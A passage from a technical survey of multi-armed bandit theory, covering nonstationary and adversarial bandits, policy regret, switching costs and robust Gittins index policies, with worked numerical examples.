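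Optimistic Thompson sampling reached low average regret sooner than Exp3 in self-play, against a best-responding opponent, and against an opponent with a fixed mixture. It also beat similar policies that used upper confidence bounds. Its lead over Exp3 shrank as the games grew. From 2 to 100 actions, the Hedge version's average regret rose in proportion to the number of actions, while Exp3's rose with the square root, as the bounds predict. Seeing nature's actions helps less when there are many unrelated entries to learn.

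Li and colleagues also repeated the test with ten arms, five actions for nature and entries from N(0.5, 2.0).

| Policy | Negative rounds | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 19.4% | 1.24 |
| Regret matching with Exp3's reward estimates | 12.6% | 1.50 |
| Optimistic Thompson sampling with Hedge | 2.5% | 1.55 |
| Optimistic Thompson sampling with regret matching | 8.8% | 1.55 |

Here the safer policies also had higher mean rewards, so a low rate of bad rounds doesn't always reduce the learner's reward. A learner that sees nature's actions can estimate the reward every arm would have given in each round, so it can exploit the current mixture and react quickly when the mixture changes.

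The table does not compare optimistic Thompson sampling with K-learning or naive UCB, because Li and colleagues left both out of this test. Their numbers also cannot safely be compared with those of O'Donoghue and colleagues, because Exp3 had negative rewards in 9.0 per cent of rounds in one study and 19.4 per cent in the other, on what should have been the same problem. A different random matrix, different settings for Exp3 or a different nature could each explain the gap. Li and colleagues say in one place that nature changes its mixture every 50 rounds and in another that it does so every round.

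The experiments also include two simulated applications. In one, a radar has to avoid a jammer. The radar sends three short pulses at a time and picks one of three frequencies for each, which gives it 27 actions. The jammer picks one frequency based on the radar's last ten actions. Optimistic Thompson sampling with Hedge cut its average regret to 0.01 in 3.7 per cent as many rounds as Exp3 and 31 per cent as many as the corresponding upper-confidence policy.

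The other application used the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. Each of 528 players sent traffic from one junction to another by one of up to five routes, and travel times depended on how many others used the same roads. For each player, the other 527 were "nature". Optimistic Thompson sampling with regret matching needed 8 per cent as many rounds as Exp3 to reach the target regret.

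The upper-confidence policy with regret matching achieved most of that saving, needing about 11 per cent as many rounds as Exp3. Replacing its upper bounds with posterior draws saved only another 3 percentage points. Both policies saw the other players' choices and used a model in which similar traffic patterns give similar travel times. Exp3 had neither advantage. The result is encouraging for commuters who can get traffic data, but none of the players was trying to make another's journey worse.

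Li and colleagues also found that as they reduced the upper-confidence bonus below the value from their proof, average regret first fell and then rose. The bonus needed for a proof can be too large in practice, so a comparison that uses it may understate how well upper-confidence methods perform.

### Does the regret really grow more slowly?

Maiti and colleagues simulated up to 100 million rounds of the running example, long enough for √T and log² T to differ clearly. They compared their own algorithm, which responds to nature's last move, with Exp3 and UCB for matrix games, running each 128 times against three opponents:

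- One always gave the most harmful reply.
- One played its minimax mixture for half the run and then gave the most harmful reply, which is the plan that exploits UCB's uneven bonuses.
- One chose between those two behaviours in the first half according to what the learner was playing, and gave the most harmful reply throughout the second half.

The plots show the logarithm of the regret against the logarithm of T. Here, regret of order √T gives a line with slope 1/2, so ten times as many rounds produce about 3.2 times as much regret. The slopes for Exp3 and UCB approached 1/2 against all three opponents. The slope for the new algorithm kept falling, as expected for regret of order log² T, which rises by only about 31 per cent between ten million and 100 million rounds. The new algorithm outperformed the others as the runs grew longer. This supports the theory in one small game, but it gives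 little reason to prefer the algorithm in a trial with a few hundred patients.

A separate set of simulations used larger games, in which the learner saw a noisy copy of the whole matrix after every round. The matrices were diagonal, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 arms and diagonal entries evenly spaced between 0.4 and 0.6. Over runs of up to ten million rounds, the slopes again approached 1/2 for Hedge and for a learner that always played the minimax mixture of its estimated matrix, while the slope for the algorithm of Maiti and colleagues fell.

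Even with 100 arms, the experiments showed no sign of the exponential growth that the bound allows. These matrices are unusually easy in that respect because their diagonal entries are all of similar size, so small errors in the estimates don't distort the minimax mixture much. Games with nearly identical arms would be a harder test.

### Recent tests of self-play

Hait and colleagues designed an algorithm to avoid occasional bad rounds when both players use it. With high probability, the duality gap is of order 1/√t for the strategies played in round t, not just for the average over the run. If the players don't see each other's actions, the best possible rate with high probability is 1/t^(1/4). After a million rounds, ignoring constants, these rates give duality gaps of about 0.001 and 0.03.

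On a benchmark of security games, their algorithm consistently did better than earlier methods that ignore the opponent's actions. It also beat simple methods that use those actions, such as playing the estimated minimax mixture most of the time and exploring at random otherwise. Abe and colleagues report that simulations of Thompson sampling in self-play agreed with the growth rates they had proved and with their exact coefficient for √T.

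In both cases the opponent follows a prescribed algorithm, so neither test shows how a policy would do against a nature that hides a column. Ito and colleagues give logarithmic bounds that cover arbitrary opponents, but neither they nor Zhang report simulations.

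## What if the best fixed arm is the wrong standard?

Low external regret means the learner earned nearly as much as the best single arm would have against the same columns. That comparison is a poor standard if no single arm does well for the whole run, or if nature would have chosen different columns had the learner kept to the best one.

### A budget for change

Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and arm 2 gives 0 for the first 500,000 rounds, and then they swap for the next 500,000. A learner that always plays arm 1 has an external regret of 0, because each arm gives a total reward of 500,000. But it gets no reward in the second half, when arm 2 would have given 1 every round.

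Dynamic regret counts this loss, but it can grow in proportion to T whatever the learner does if nature is unrestricted. A useful bound therefore needs a limit on how much nature can change the rewards.

Besbes and colleagues set this limit with a *variation budget*, V. Each round uses an amount equal to the largest change in any arm's mean reward since the previous round, and the total over the whole run may be at most V. The swap above uses 1 unit, whether it happens at once or gradually. In the running example, if nature plays 1 with probability q, the arms have means 2q/3 and (1 − q)/3. Moving q from 0 to 1 then uses 2/3 of a unit, so a budget of 10 allows fifteen such moves. Nature fixes all the means in advance.

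The benchmark here is the arm with the highest mean in each round, not the arm that happens to pay most. If q stays at 1/3, both arms have a mean of 2/9 and every learner has a dynamic regret of 0 in this sense. With this benchmark, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

for V between 1/K and T/K. Even a constant budget makes the regret grow faster than √T, and a budget proportional to T makes it linear.

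### Restarting Exp3

Besbes and colleagues come close to this rate with a policy called Rexp3, which runs Exp3 for a batch of Δ rounds, discards everything it has learned, and starts again. The batch length must balance two losses.

One is Exp3's external regret within the batch, which is at most about 2.63√(ΔK ln K). The other is the gap between the batch's best fixed arm and the best arm of each round. Let V_b be the amount of variation within the batch. If the best fixed arm were ever more than 2V_b worse than some other arm, that other arm would be better throughout the batch, because neither mean can move by more than V_b. This is impossible, so the gap is at most 2V_b per round, or 2V_bΔ per batch. Adding up T/Δ batches gives

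dynamic regret ≤ 2.63 × T√(K ln K / Δ) + 2ΔV.

Longer batches make the first term smaller and the second larger. Leaving out the constants and setting the terms equal gives Δ^(3/2) = T√(K ln K)/V, and so

Δ = (K ln K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3).

With two arms, a budget of 10 and a million rounds, each batch lasts about 2,400 rounds. Over all batches, Exp3's regret is at most 63,000 and drift within batches adds at most 48,000, so the total regret is at most 111,000, or 0.11 per round. Short batches also need more exploration. Rexp3 pulls arms uniformly at random in about 18,000 rounds, compared with about 900 for a single run of Exp3 over the full million.

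In simulations with two arms and a budget of 3, the regret of Rexp3 grew roughly like T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3). The 2019 journal version adds a smoother policy, Exp3.S, which never restarts. After every round, Exp3.S gives each arm a small share of the total weight, so an arm that did badly can recover quickly once it improves. Besbes and colleagues prove the same rate for it with an extra logarithmic factor in T.

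### Why no policy can do much better

The lower bound uses many changes that are each too small to detect. Here is the construction with numbers for two arms, a budget of 10 and a million rounds:

1. Nature cuts the run into about 1,080 blocks of 930 rounds.
2. For each block it picks one arm at random. That arm pays 1 with probability 0.5093, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.5.
3. Each change of the better arm uses about 0.0093 of the budget, so the total stays within 10 even if the better arm changes after every block.
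4. Detecting such a small difference takes on the order of 10,000 pulls, and the block has only 930 rounds. Earlier blocks don't help, because nature makes a fresh choice each time.
5. The learner therefore pulls the worse arm in at least 30 per cent of rounds on average and loses about 2,800 in total.

This is far below Rexp3's guarantee of 111,000. Both bounds grow at the same rate in T and V, but they leave a wide range for the true figure in this example.

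A few large changes are easier to handle than many small ones. If the best arm changes only a fixed number of times, policies designed for that case have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Ten large jumps and a thousand small ones can have the same budget V, so a policy designed using only V has to allow for the small ones.

### Upper confidence bounds with a limited memory

Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, adapt upper-confidence policies to the same problem. Their starting point is MOSS, a version of UCB1 by Audibert and Bubeck with the bonus

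√(max(ln(T/(Kn)), 0) / n)

after n pulls. The bonus disappears once an arm has had T/K pulls, which would be its share if the learner divided its pulls equally. This removes the logarithm from UCB1's worst-case regret when the means are fixed. Wei and Srivastava study three ways of discarding old rewards, all based on the length τ = K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), which is about 2,700 rounds in the example:

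- Resetting MOSS starts again every τ rounds.
- Sliding-window MOSS uses only the rewards from the last τ rounds. The learner never has to start from nothing, but it must store the whole window.
- Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past reward by 1 − 1/τ in each round. A reward from 2,700 rounds ago then counts 37 per cent as much as a new one. The learner needs to store only two numbers per arm.

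The bounds for the resetting and sliding-window policies grow as (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), while the bound for discounted UCB has an extra factor of ln T. But the constants are large. In the example, the bound for resetting MOSS is about 1.4 million, more than a learner could lose in a million rounds.

All three policies are deterministic, and an oblivious nature can defeat any deterministic policy if it can set the rewards freely. With two arms, nature must swap the rewards every time the policy changes arms. A variation budget of 10 allows only ten full swaps, which protects these policies. Without that limit, they would need randomisation for protection.

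A learner can also discard rewards too quickly. Sliding-window UCB commonly uses a window of about √(T ln T) rounds, or 3,700 in a run of a million. Its regret is of order √(T ln T) if the gap between the arms stays fixed as T grows. But *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that the worst-case regret is of order T^(3/4), apart from logarithms, if the gap can shrink with T, even when the means never change during a run. A few thousand observations can't reliably separate two arms whose means differ by a few hundredths, and the window never holds more.

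### When the learner doesn't know the budget

These policies all need V to set the length of their memory, but a clinic or an advertiser will rarely know how much conditions will change. In 2019, Besbes and colleagues left open whether a learner could do as well without knowing V.

Suk and Kpotufe answered this in 2022 with an algorithm called META. It tracks *significant shifts*, which *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) describes as changes that matter because they add up to large differences in reward. Let S be the number of these shifts. As Xiaojin Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, summarises the result, META's dynamic regret is at most of the order of the smaller of

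√(K(S + 1)T) and √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

apart from logarithms, without the learner knowing S or V. If nature spends a budget of 10 on ten large jumps, the first expression is about 4,700 for two arms and a million rounds. The second is about 28,600 and covers the case where nature spreads the budget over a thousand small changes. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* extends the idea to a continuous range of arms, where neighbouring arms have similar rewards, and proves regret of order S^(1/3) T^(2/3).

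Not knowing the budget increases regret when rewards contain little noise. With no noise at all, one pull reveals an arm's current mean, and a learner who knows that V is at least 1 can achieve regret of order √(KVT). In the example, that is about 4,500 instead of 27,000. The remaining regret comes from checking whether other arms have improved. Zhang isolates this source of regret in a family of problems such as one where arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, while arm 2 gives 1/4 but may jump to 3/4 at some unknown time.

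A learner that knows V is 0 pulls each arm once and never needs to check arm 2 again. Without that knowledge, it must choose between checking often and discovering changes late, as it does with noisy rewards. If it checks with probability 1/1,000 in each round, it loses about 250 in reward over a million rounds if nothing changes, and about another 250 if arm 2 improves. Checking only once in 25,000 rounds cuts the first loss to 10 but raises the second to more than 6,000.

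Zhang proves that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. A learner who doesn't know V must therefore sometimes do worse than one who does, by a factor that grows at least as fast as (T/K)^(1/4). This is consistent with META's guarantee, because with ordinary noise a regret of √(KT) is unavoidable in the worst case even if nothing changes. Whether one policy can adapt to both an unknown budget and an unknown, low level of noise remains open.

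A single policy can control both kinds of regret when rewards are noiseless and nature fixes them in advance. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) presents such a policy. If the rewards change N times, its external regret is of order √T and its dynamic regret is of order √(NT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner must know an upper limit on N.

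### When nature reacts to the learner

Dynamic regret still treats nature's choices as fixed, so it doesn't count any harm the learner causes by influencing them. Suppose two arms always pay the same as each other, so dynamic regret is always zero. Both pay 1 in the first round. If the learner starts with arm 2, both keep paying 1 forever. If it starts with arm 1, both pay 0 from then on.

The learner can't know this in advance, so suppose it tosses a coin. It earns T with probability 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Its external and dynamic regret are both 0, since the two arms always give the same reward in any given round. But always playing arm 2 would have earned T, so the policy regret, which accounts for nature's reaction, is (T − 1)/2 on average.

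Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, generalize this example by proving that for every learner there is an adaptive nature that causes policy regret proportional to T. Let p be the probability of the arm that the learner is most likely to pull first, which is at least 1/K. Nature gives a reward of 1 in every round unless the learner pulls that arm first, in which case all rewards after the first round are 0. The policy regret is then p(T − 1). A better algorithm cannot avoid this, because the learner makes the decisive choice before it has observed anything.

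Arora and colleagues point out that a learner could even achieve low external regret by provoking nature into making every arm equally bad.

Exp3 can fail in a similar way. In another of their examples, nature runs a copy of the loss-based version of Exp3 on the learner's history and sets each arm's reward to 1 minus the probability that the copy gives that arm. If the learner uses the same algorithm with two arms, its expected reward in each round is 1 − p₁² − p₂², which is never more than 1/2. A learner who always plays arm 1 does much better, because the copy records a loss every time and shifts its probability to arm 2, which pushes arm 1's reward towards 1.

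Over a million rounds with the usual learning rate, Exp3 earns at most 500,000 on average, while always playing arm 1 earns about 999,000. Exp3's external regret is still at most about 1,700.

### Nature with a short memory

The impossibility result depends on nature being able to lower rewards forever in response to one early pull. Arora and colleagues show that if the rewards in each round can depend only on the current pull and the m pulls before it, any algorithm with low external regret can be modified to have low policy regret. The learner plays the same arm for a batch of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and gives the algorithm only the average reward from the batch.

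After the first m rounds of a batch, nature remembers only the current arm, so the rewards are the same as if the learner had always played it. Earlier arms can affect at most m rounds per batch. If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the new one satisfies

policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

For Exp3, the first term grows like √τ and the second shrinks like 1/τ. A batch length of order T^(1/3) balances them and gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). With two arms and a million rounds, the paper's formula sets τ to about 47. If m is 1, the first two terms add up to about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. The learner can run the method without knowing m, as long as its batches are long enough.

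### The price of switching

A switching cost is a simple case of a one-round memory. The learner loses an extra 1 whenever it pulls a different arm from the one it pulled last. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, give the example of changing financial advisers, which means ending one contract and negotiating another. They prove that the worst-case regret, including these costs, must be at least of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. This holds even if nature fixes the rewards in advance. If the learner could see every arm's reward after each round, it could achieve regret of order √T.

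In the proof, the learner can find out which arm is better only by switching. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) gave an earlier construction in which the rewards of both arms follow the same random walk, with one arm slightly above the other. A learner who stays on one arm sees only the walk and cannot tell which arm is better. But a random walk over T rounds typically wanders a distance of order √T, far outside the range from 0 to 1. Independent noise around a fixed mean would stay in a narrower range, but the learner could then average many rewards from each arm and compare the averages after a single switch.

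Dekel and colleagues use a compromise, the *multi-scale random walk*. The value in round t is the value from an earlier round plus fresh noise. The earlier round's number is t with the last 1 in its binary form changed to a 0, so round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000). Each value is the sum of at most about log₂ T noise terms, so the rewards stay in range. For each switch, at most about log₂ T of the rounds after it build directly on rounds before it, which limits what the learner can find out from the switch.

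Suppose one arm is better by ε. Ignoring logarithms, the learner either makes about 1/ε² switches to find it or loses an amount of order εT. Both quantities equal T^(2/3) when ε is T^(−1/3). By the same argument, nature can force any policy with regret of order √T before switching costs, including Exp3, to switch arms on the order of T times, up to logarithms.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has now determined the worst-case rate up to a constant factor. It is

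K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (log(2 + T/K))^(2/3),

or T if that is smaller. The simple method of playing one arm throughout each block is therefore not optimal. With two arms and a million rounds, the denominator is about 5.6, although the constants in the proof may outweigh this gain.

Gan's learner usually plays two arms in each block and switches between them at a random time. It gives the most weight to rewards just before and just after the switch, where fluctuations that affect both arms tend to cancel. It also occasionally detours to a newly drawn arm, and is more likely to do so after a poor reward. If poor rewards tend to persist, these detours raise the learner's reward enough to offset the loss from keeping the same arms for a whole block.

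### Does Nash-value regret have the same problem?

Nash-value regret avoids the objection if the payoff matrix A is fixed and the past affects only nature's choice of column. The minimax mixture earns at least v per round on average against every column, so a learner who knew A could have secured the benchmark T·v even against a nature that reacts to every pull.

But it can avoid the objection and still be an undemanding standard. One example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which nature cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous action.

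| | Nature cooperates | Nature defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates** | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Learner defects** | 1 | 0.2 |

The game value is 0.2, which the learner can guarantee by always defecting. Against this nature, a constant defector earns 0.2 per round after the first. It has no external regret, since defecting pays more in both columns, and no Nash-value regret. But a constant cooperator earns 0.6 per round, so the defector's policy regret is about 0.4 per round. The cooperator has no policy regret over a long run, but its external regret is 0.4 per round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether no policy regret implies no external regret, and this example shows that it need not.

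Policy regret can also be too lenient. Suppose nature always plays the column in which the learner's previous arm pays 0 in the running example. Any fixed arm then earns nothing after the first round. A learner who always plays arm 1 has almost no policy regret but earns 2/9 less per round than the minimax mixture.

The defence of Nash-value regret fails if past play changes the payoffs. With a switching cost of 1 in the running example, the minimax mixture changes arms with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 in each round, so it loses 4/9 per round to switching costs while earning 2/9. If nature knows the learner's last arm, it can make that arm's payoff 0. Since a switch costs 1 and can bring in at most 2/3, the learner's best guarantee is to keep its first arm forever and earn nothing, so it cannot guarantee the benchmark of 2/9 per round.

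In a clinical trial, heavy use of treatment 1 might cause resistance and lower its cure rate among patients with trait 1 from 2/3 to 1/3. The game value would then fall from 2/9 to 1/6. Judging the doctors against 1/6 would ignore the harm their earlier choices did, while judging them against 2/9 could blame them for resistance they could not avoid.

Adding the altered payoffs to the matrix as extra columns doesn't solve this. In the example where the first pull decides everything, the matrix would have one column of ones and one column of zeros. Its value is 0, because nature could play the zeros from the start, so every learner would meet the benchmark. A Markov decision process is a better model because it can record the level of resistance as a state and describe how each treatment changes it. Dekel and colleagues' lower bound of T^(2/3) carries over to such processes when nature controls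 the rewards, because the last arm played is a simple kind of state.

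## What is the robust policy when the learner only partly trusts its model?

Most of the learners so far started without knowing their arms' rewards. But a company choosing between research projects, or a hospital with years of records, may start with a full set of estimated probabilities and suspect that some are wrong. If the estimates were exact, a classical theorem would give the best policy. In the robust version, nature can change the probabilities, within limits or subject to a penalty, and the learner seeks the policy with the best worst case.

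### The Gittins index

In the classical discounted bandit, each arm is a Markov chain, so its next state depends only on its present one. Pulling arm i in state x_i yields a known reward r_i(x_i) and moves that arm to a new state with known probabilities. The other arms stay as they are. The learner weights a reward t rounds from now by β^t, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1, and maximises the expected discounted total. A slot machine with an unknown winning probability fits this description if its state is the learner's record of wins and losses.

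Dynamic programming solves the problem in principle, but ten arms with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) repeat a story about a well-known researcher who was asked how he would react if someone solved the multi-armed bandit problem, and who replied that it was not the sort of problem that can be solved.

John Gittins solved it by showing that the learner can rate each arm separately. An arm's *Gittins index* depends only on its own state x:

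ν(x) = max over τ of E[Σ β^t r(X_t)] / E[Σ β^t].

Here X_t is the arm's state after t pulls, and both sums run over the rounds before τ. The stopping time τ is a rule for when to quit the arm, based only on what the arm has done so far. The learner must pull at least once. The index is therefore the best reward per round, with discounting, that a learner can get from the arm by choosing when to quit. Scully and Terenin describe the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

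Suppose a new arm is equally likely to be good or bad, and gives a reward of 1 every round if it is good and 0 if it is bad. One pull reveals which. With β = 0.9, a learner who quits after a 0 and otherwise continues forever expects a discounted reward of ½ × 10 = 5. The expected discounted number of rounds is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, so the index is 5/5.5, or about 0.91. The learner should therefore try this arm before settling for one that always gives 0.9, even though the new arm's expected reward on the first pull is only 0.5.

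Gittins's theorem states that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. The theorem requires the arms to be independent, meaning that nothing that happens on one arm changes the probabilities on another.

### How a slightly wrong model can mislead the learner

The index policy relies on conditional probabilities, which can be badly wrong even if the original model was nearly right. Moseley, Newman and colleagues (2025) show this in *Robust Gittins for Stochastic Scheduling* for a machine that processes jobs of random length. The scheduler may interrupt a job at any time and wants to minimize the average completion time. The jobs correspond to the arms, and a Gittins index policy is optimal if the scheduler knows the distributions of their lengths.

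Suppose a scheduler has 100 short jobs and one job that takes exactly 10,000 minutes. Under its model, each short job takes 1 minute, apart from a one-in-a-million chance that it takes a million minutes. In reality, the usual length is 1.01 minutes. Under the model, any short job still running after 1 minute must be a million-minute job, so the scheduler sets it aside. It does this with all 100 short jobs, then runs the 10,000-minute job while each of them still needs 0.6 seconds. The average completion time is over 10,000 minutes, compared with about 150 under the right model.

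Moseley and colleagues prove that errors of this kind, however small, can multiply the average completion time by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of jobs. If the ordinary policy would interrupt a job after q minutes, their robust policy runs it for another (α − 1)q minutes, where α measures how far the model may be off. The resulting average is at most α⁶ times the optimum. With α = 1.01, as in the example, the average is at most about 6 per cent above the optimum.

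### Two limits on nature

Moseley and colleagues fix the error in advance. In a robust bandit, nature may instead choose new probabilities after every pull. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Gittins’ theorem under uncertainty*, summarise a model by Caro and Das Gupta, in which each arm i comes with a set U_i(x_i) of permitted transition probabilities for each state. Let x be the list of all the arms' states. The value V(x) of the game then satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*,

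V(x) = max over i of [r_i(x_i) + β × min over p in U_i(x_i) of E_p V(x′)],

where x′ is the new list of states, which differs from x only for arm i. Nature chooses p after seeing which arm the learner has pulled. The learner therefore gains nothing by randomising, unlike in the matrix games where nature cannot see the draw.

The drawback of a fixed set is that nature can use its most extreme member as freely as its most plausible one. Kim and Lim (2016), in *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems*, let nature choose almost any distribution but make it pay for straying from the learner's model. The payment goes to the learner and equals θ times the *relative entropy*,

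I(p‖κ) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j/κ_j),

where κ is the model's distribution over next states. This is zero if p = κ and grows as the two move apart. It is infinite if p gives positive probability to an outcome that the model rules out. A large θ represents a learner with great confidence in the model.

Nature's problem has an exact solution. Write g_j for the discounted future value if the arm moves to state j. Nature wants to minimise Σ p_j g_j + θ I(p‖κ). Define

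p*_j = κ_j exp(−g_j/θ)/Z, where Z = E_κ[exp(−g/θ)].

Taking logarithms gives g_j = −θ log Z − θ log(p*_j/κ_j), and substituting this into nature's objective gives

Σ p_j g_j + θ I(p‖κ) = −θ log Z + θ I(p‖p*).

The last term is never negative, and is zero only if p = p*. Nature therefore chooses p*, and the worst-case value is

−θ log E_κ[exp(−g/θ)].

Yu (2014), in *On Robust Arm-Acquiring Bandit Problems*, reaches the same p* by setting derivatives to zero.

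A fair coin pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With θ = 1, nature lowers the chance of heads to 0.27 and the coin is worth 0.38 to the learner, of which 0.27 is the expected payout and 0.11 is nature's penalty. With θ = 10, the chance of heads is 0.475 and the coin is worth 0.49. When the stakes are small compared with θ, the value is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. K-learning used the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raised an arm's score there but lowers it here.

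The right θ depends on how much is at stake. A θ of 10 barely affects a single coin toss for 1 unit, but it can matter a lot when the toss decides the rewards of many later rounds.

### Why independent arms become dependent

Suppose an arm pays nothing on its first pull, which reveals whether it will pay 1 or 0 in every later round. The model gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. With β = 0.9, good news is worth 9 to the learner at the time of the pull. If there is no other arm, bad news is worth 0, and with θ = 10 nature lowers the chance of good news to 0.29. If the learner also has an arm that always pays 0.8, bad news is worth 7.2, because the learner can switch. Nature then has less to gain from bad news, so it lowers the chance of good news only to 0.46.

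The first arm's probabilities therefore depend on what the second arm currently offers, even though the arms are independent in the model. Kim and Lim identify this dependence as the reason index policies are not optimal in the robust problem. Cohen and Treetanthiploet explain that the same happens with fixed sets, because nature's choice may depend on the states of all the arms.

One can still define a natural *robust Gittins index* by replacing each arm's expected values in the usual definition with nature's worst case for that arm alone. But a learner who ranks the arms by this index can choose the wrong one. A small example shows this with a version of Pandora's box, a problem in which a learner pays to open boxes and keeps the reward from one of them. Scully and Terenin explain that Gittins indices give an exact solution to Pandora's box when the boxes are independent and their distributions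 are known. A closed box's index is the smallest guaranteed reward that would make opening the box not worthwhile.

Suppose each of two boxes costs 1 to open:

- Box A contains either 20 or 0 with equal probability, or a certain 14. Nature chooses which of these two distributions applies when the learner opens the box.
- Box B contains 16 or 0 with equal probability, and nature cannot change this.

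If the learner already had a sure 13, nature would put the certain 14 in box A. Opening it would gain 1 and cost 1, so box A's robust index is 13. Box B's index is 14, because its expected gain over 14 is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the cost of opening it. The index policy therefore opens box B first. If it finds 16 it stops, and if it finds 0 it opens box A. The learner then has nothing to fall back on, so nature puts the gamble in box A, which makes opening it worth 10 − 1 = 9. The policy's expected payoff is ½ × 16 + ½ × 9 − 1 = 11.5.

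If the learner opens box A first and finds a 0, it can still open box B for a net gain of 8 − 1 = 7. The gamble then gives ½ × 20 + ½ × 7 = 13.5, so nature again prefers it to the certain 14. After paying to open box A, the learner gets 12.5, which is 1 more than it gets under the index policy. The index policy calculates box A's index from the certain 14, but nature chooses the gamble, which would give box A an index of 18.

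### When to give up on an arm

Although the robust index can put the arms in the wrong order, it still identifies the arms that the learner should abandon. Suppose the learner may retire at any time and receive a single payment M. Consider each arm alone with this option, and let its index be the smallest M at which retiring at once is optimal. Yu describes the policy that Caro and Das Gupta and Kim and Lim all found to be optimal, called *project-by-project retirement*:

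- Permanently abandon every arm whose index is at most M.
- Keep playing as long as some arm has an index above M.

The policy leaves open which of the remaining arms to pull. Let V_i be the value of arm i alone with the retirement option, and V₋ᵢ the value of all the other arms with that option. The proof rests on the inequality

V₋ᵢ ≤ V ≤ V₋ᵢ + (V_i − M).

If arm i's index is at most M, then V_i = M and the bracket is zero. The two outer quantities are then equal, so the learner loses nothing by discarding the arm.

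The left half of the inequality holds because the learner can ignore arm i. The right half follows by induction on the number of rounds left. When the learner pulls arm i, the other arms don't change, so their value is constant. Adding a constant to every outcome raises the worst case by that constant and doesn't affect nature's choice. Discounting can only shrink the other arms' surplus over M, so the bound holds with one more round. The same argument works, with the roles exchanged, when the learner pulls another arm. Having arm i available therefore adds at most its own surplus over retirement, even though nature reacts to all the arms together.

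Yu argues that a similar policy is optimal when new projects keep arriving. But the proof uses a lemma that is false in general. The lemma implies that a project with k + 1 rounds left is worth at least as much as anything it might turn into with k rounds left. This is false when a poor project has a small chance of becoming an excellent one.

### How well do the robust indices perform?

In the example with the boxes, the index policy gets 8 per cent less than the optimum. Caro and Das Gupta found it near-optimal in a project selection problem, but computing it took more work than solving an ordinary bandit. They therefore proposed a *Lagrangian index*, named after the technique of replacing a constraint with a penalty for breaking it. It needs only as much computation as ordinary Gittins indices, and it came within 1 per cent of the robust optimum in the same problem. This is encouraging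 for project selection, but the loss could be larger in other problems.

Kim and Lim also derived bounds on how much the robust Gittins index can lose. They tested the index on a webpage design problem in which the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems* reports that when the model was wrong, the robust index earned more on average than the classical one, and its results varied much less between tests. A company that will run the process only once benefits as much from the lower variation as from the higher average.

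Cohen and Treetanthiploet object that both models fix the amount of uncertainty, so it isn't clear how to include learning. This is only partly right for Kim and Lim, whose model can include Bayesian updating but whose penalty doesn't change with experience. With θ = 1, nature can lower a fair coin's chance of heads to 0.27 even after the learner has tossed it a million times.

### An index theorem with a weaker aim

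Cohen and Treetanthiploet recover an index theorem by redefining "optimal". They work with costs, but the argument is the same for rewards. For any uncertain reward X, let ℰ(X) be its smallest expected value over the distributions nature may use. They call this a *nonlinear expectation*, because the value of two rewards together can differ from the sum of their separate values. If a coin's chance of heads can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, a ticket that pays 1 for heads is worth 0.3 in the worst case, and so is one that pays 1 for tails. The two tickets together are worth 1, because exactly one of them always pays.

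The theorem needs two assumptions about nature. First, each arm has its own set of permitted distributions, and nature combines them independently. Second, the valuations for each arm alone are consistent over time, meaning that valuing a reward in two stages, tomorrow and then today, gives the same answer as valuing it directly today.

With several arms this consistency no longer holds, because the learner's choices determine what it finds out and when. Treetanthiploet (2019) points out in *Multi-armed bandits under uncertainty aversion* that a learner who maximised ℰ of its total reward might make a plan today and refuse to follow it tomorrow. The robust Bellman equation avoids this by letting nature choose afresh in every round, but this makes the arms dependent.

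Let H be the discounted total reward of a policy. One could measure the policy's worst-case value by the largest fixed fee C that a learner would pay for it, which satisfies ℰ(H − C) = 0. The ordinary robust aim is to find the policy with the highest such fee. Cohen and Treetanthiploet let the fee vary with the course of play. A *compensator* is a random fee Y with

ℰ(H − Y) = 0.

The learner must know each instalment before the pull it pays for, and at every later stage the remaining rewards must still be worth the remaining fees. A policy is optimal in this relaxed sense if we can assign a compensator to every policy so that, whatever happens, this policy's fee is at least as high as any other's. The theorem is that always pulling the arm with the highest robust Gittins index is optimal in this sense.

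If the learner fully trusts one distribution, H and Y have the same expected value, so the policy with the highest fee also has the highest expected reward, which is Gittins's original theorem. With several permitted distributions, the one that minimises H − Y need not minimise H. The index policy can therefore satisfy the new criterion and still have a lower worst-case reward than another policy, so the theorem for the new criterion doesn't conflict with the negative results of Kim and Lim and of Caro and Das Gupta.

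The proof adapts an argument by Richard Weber, and it has four steps:

1. Charge the learner a fee for every pull, equal to the arm's index. This is the highest fee at which playing the arm is still worthwhile.
2. When the index falls to a new low, lower the fee to match. When the index rises, leave the fee alone.
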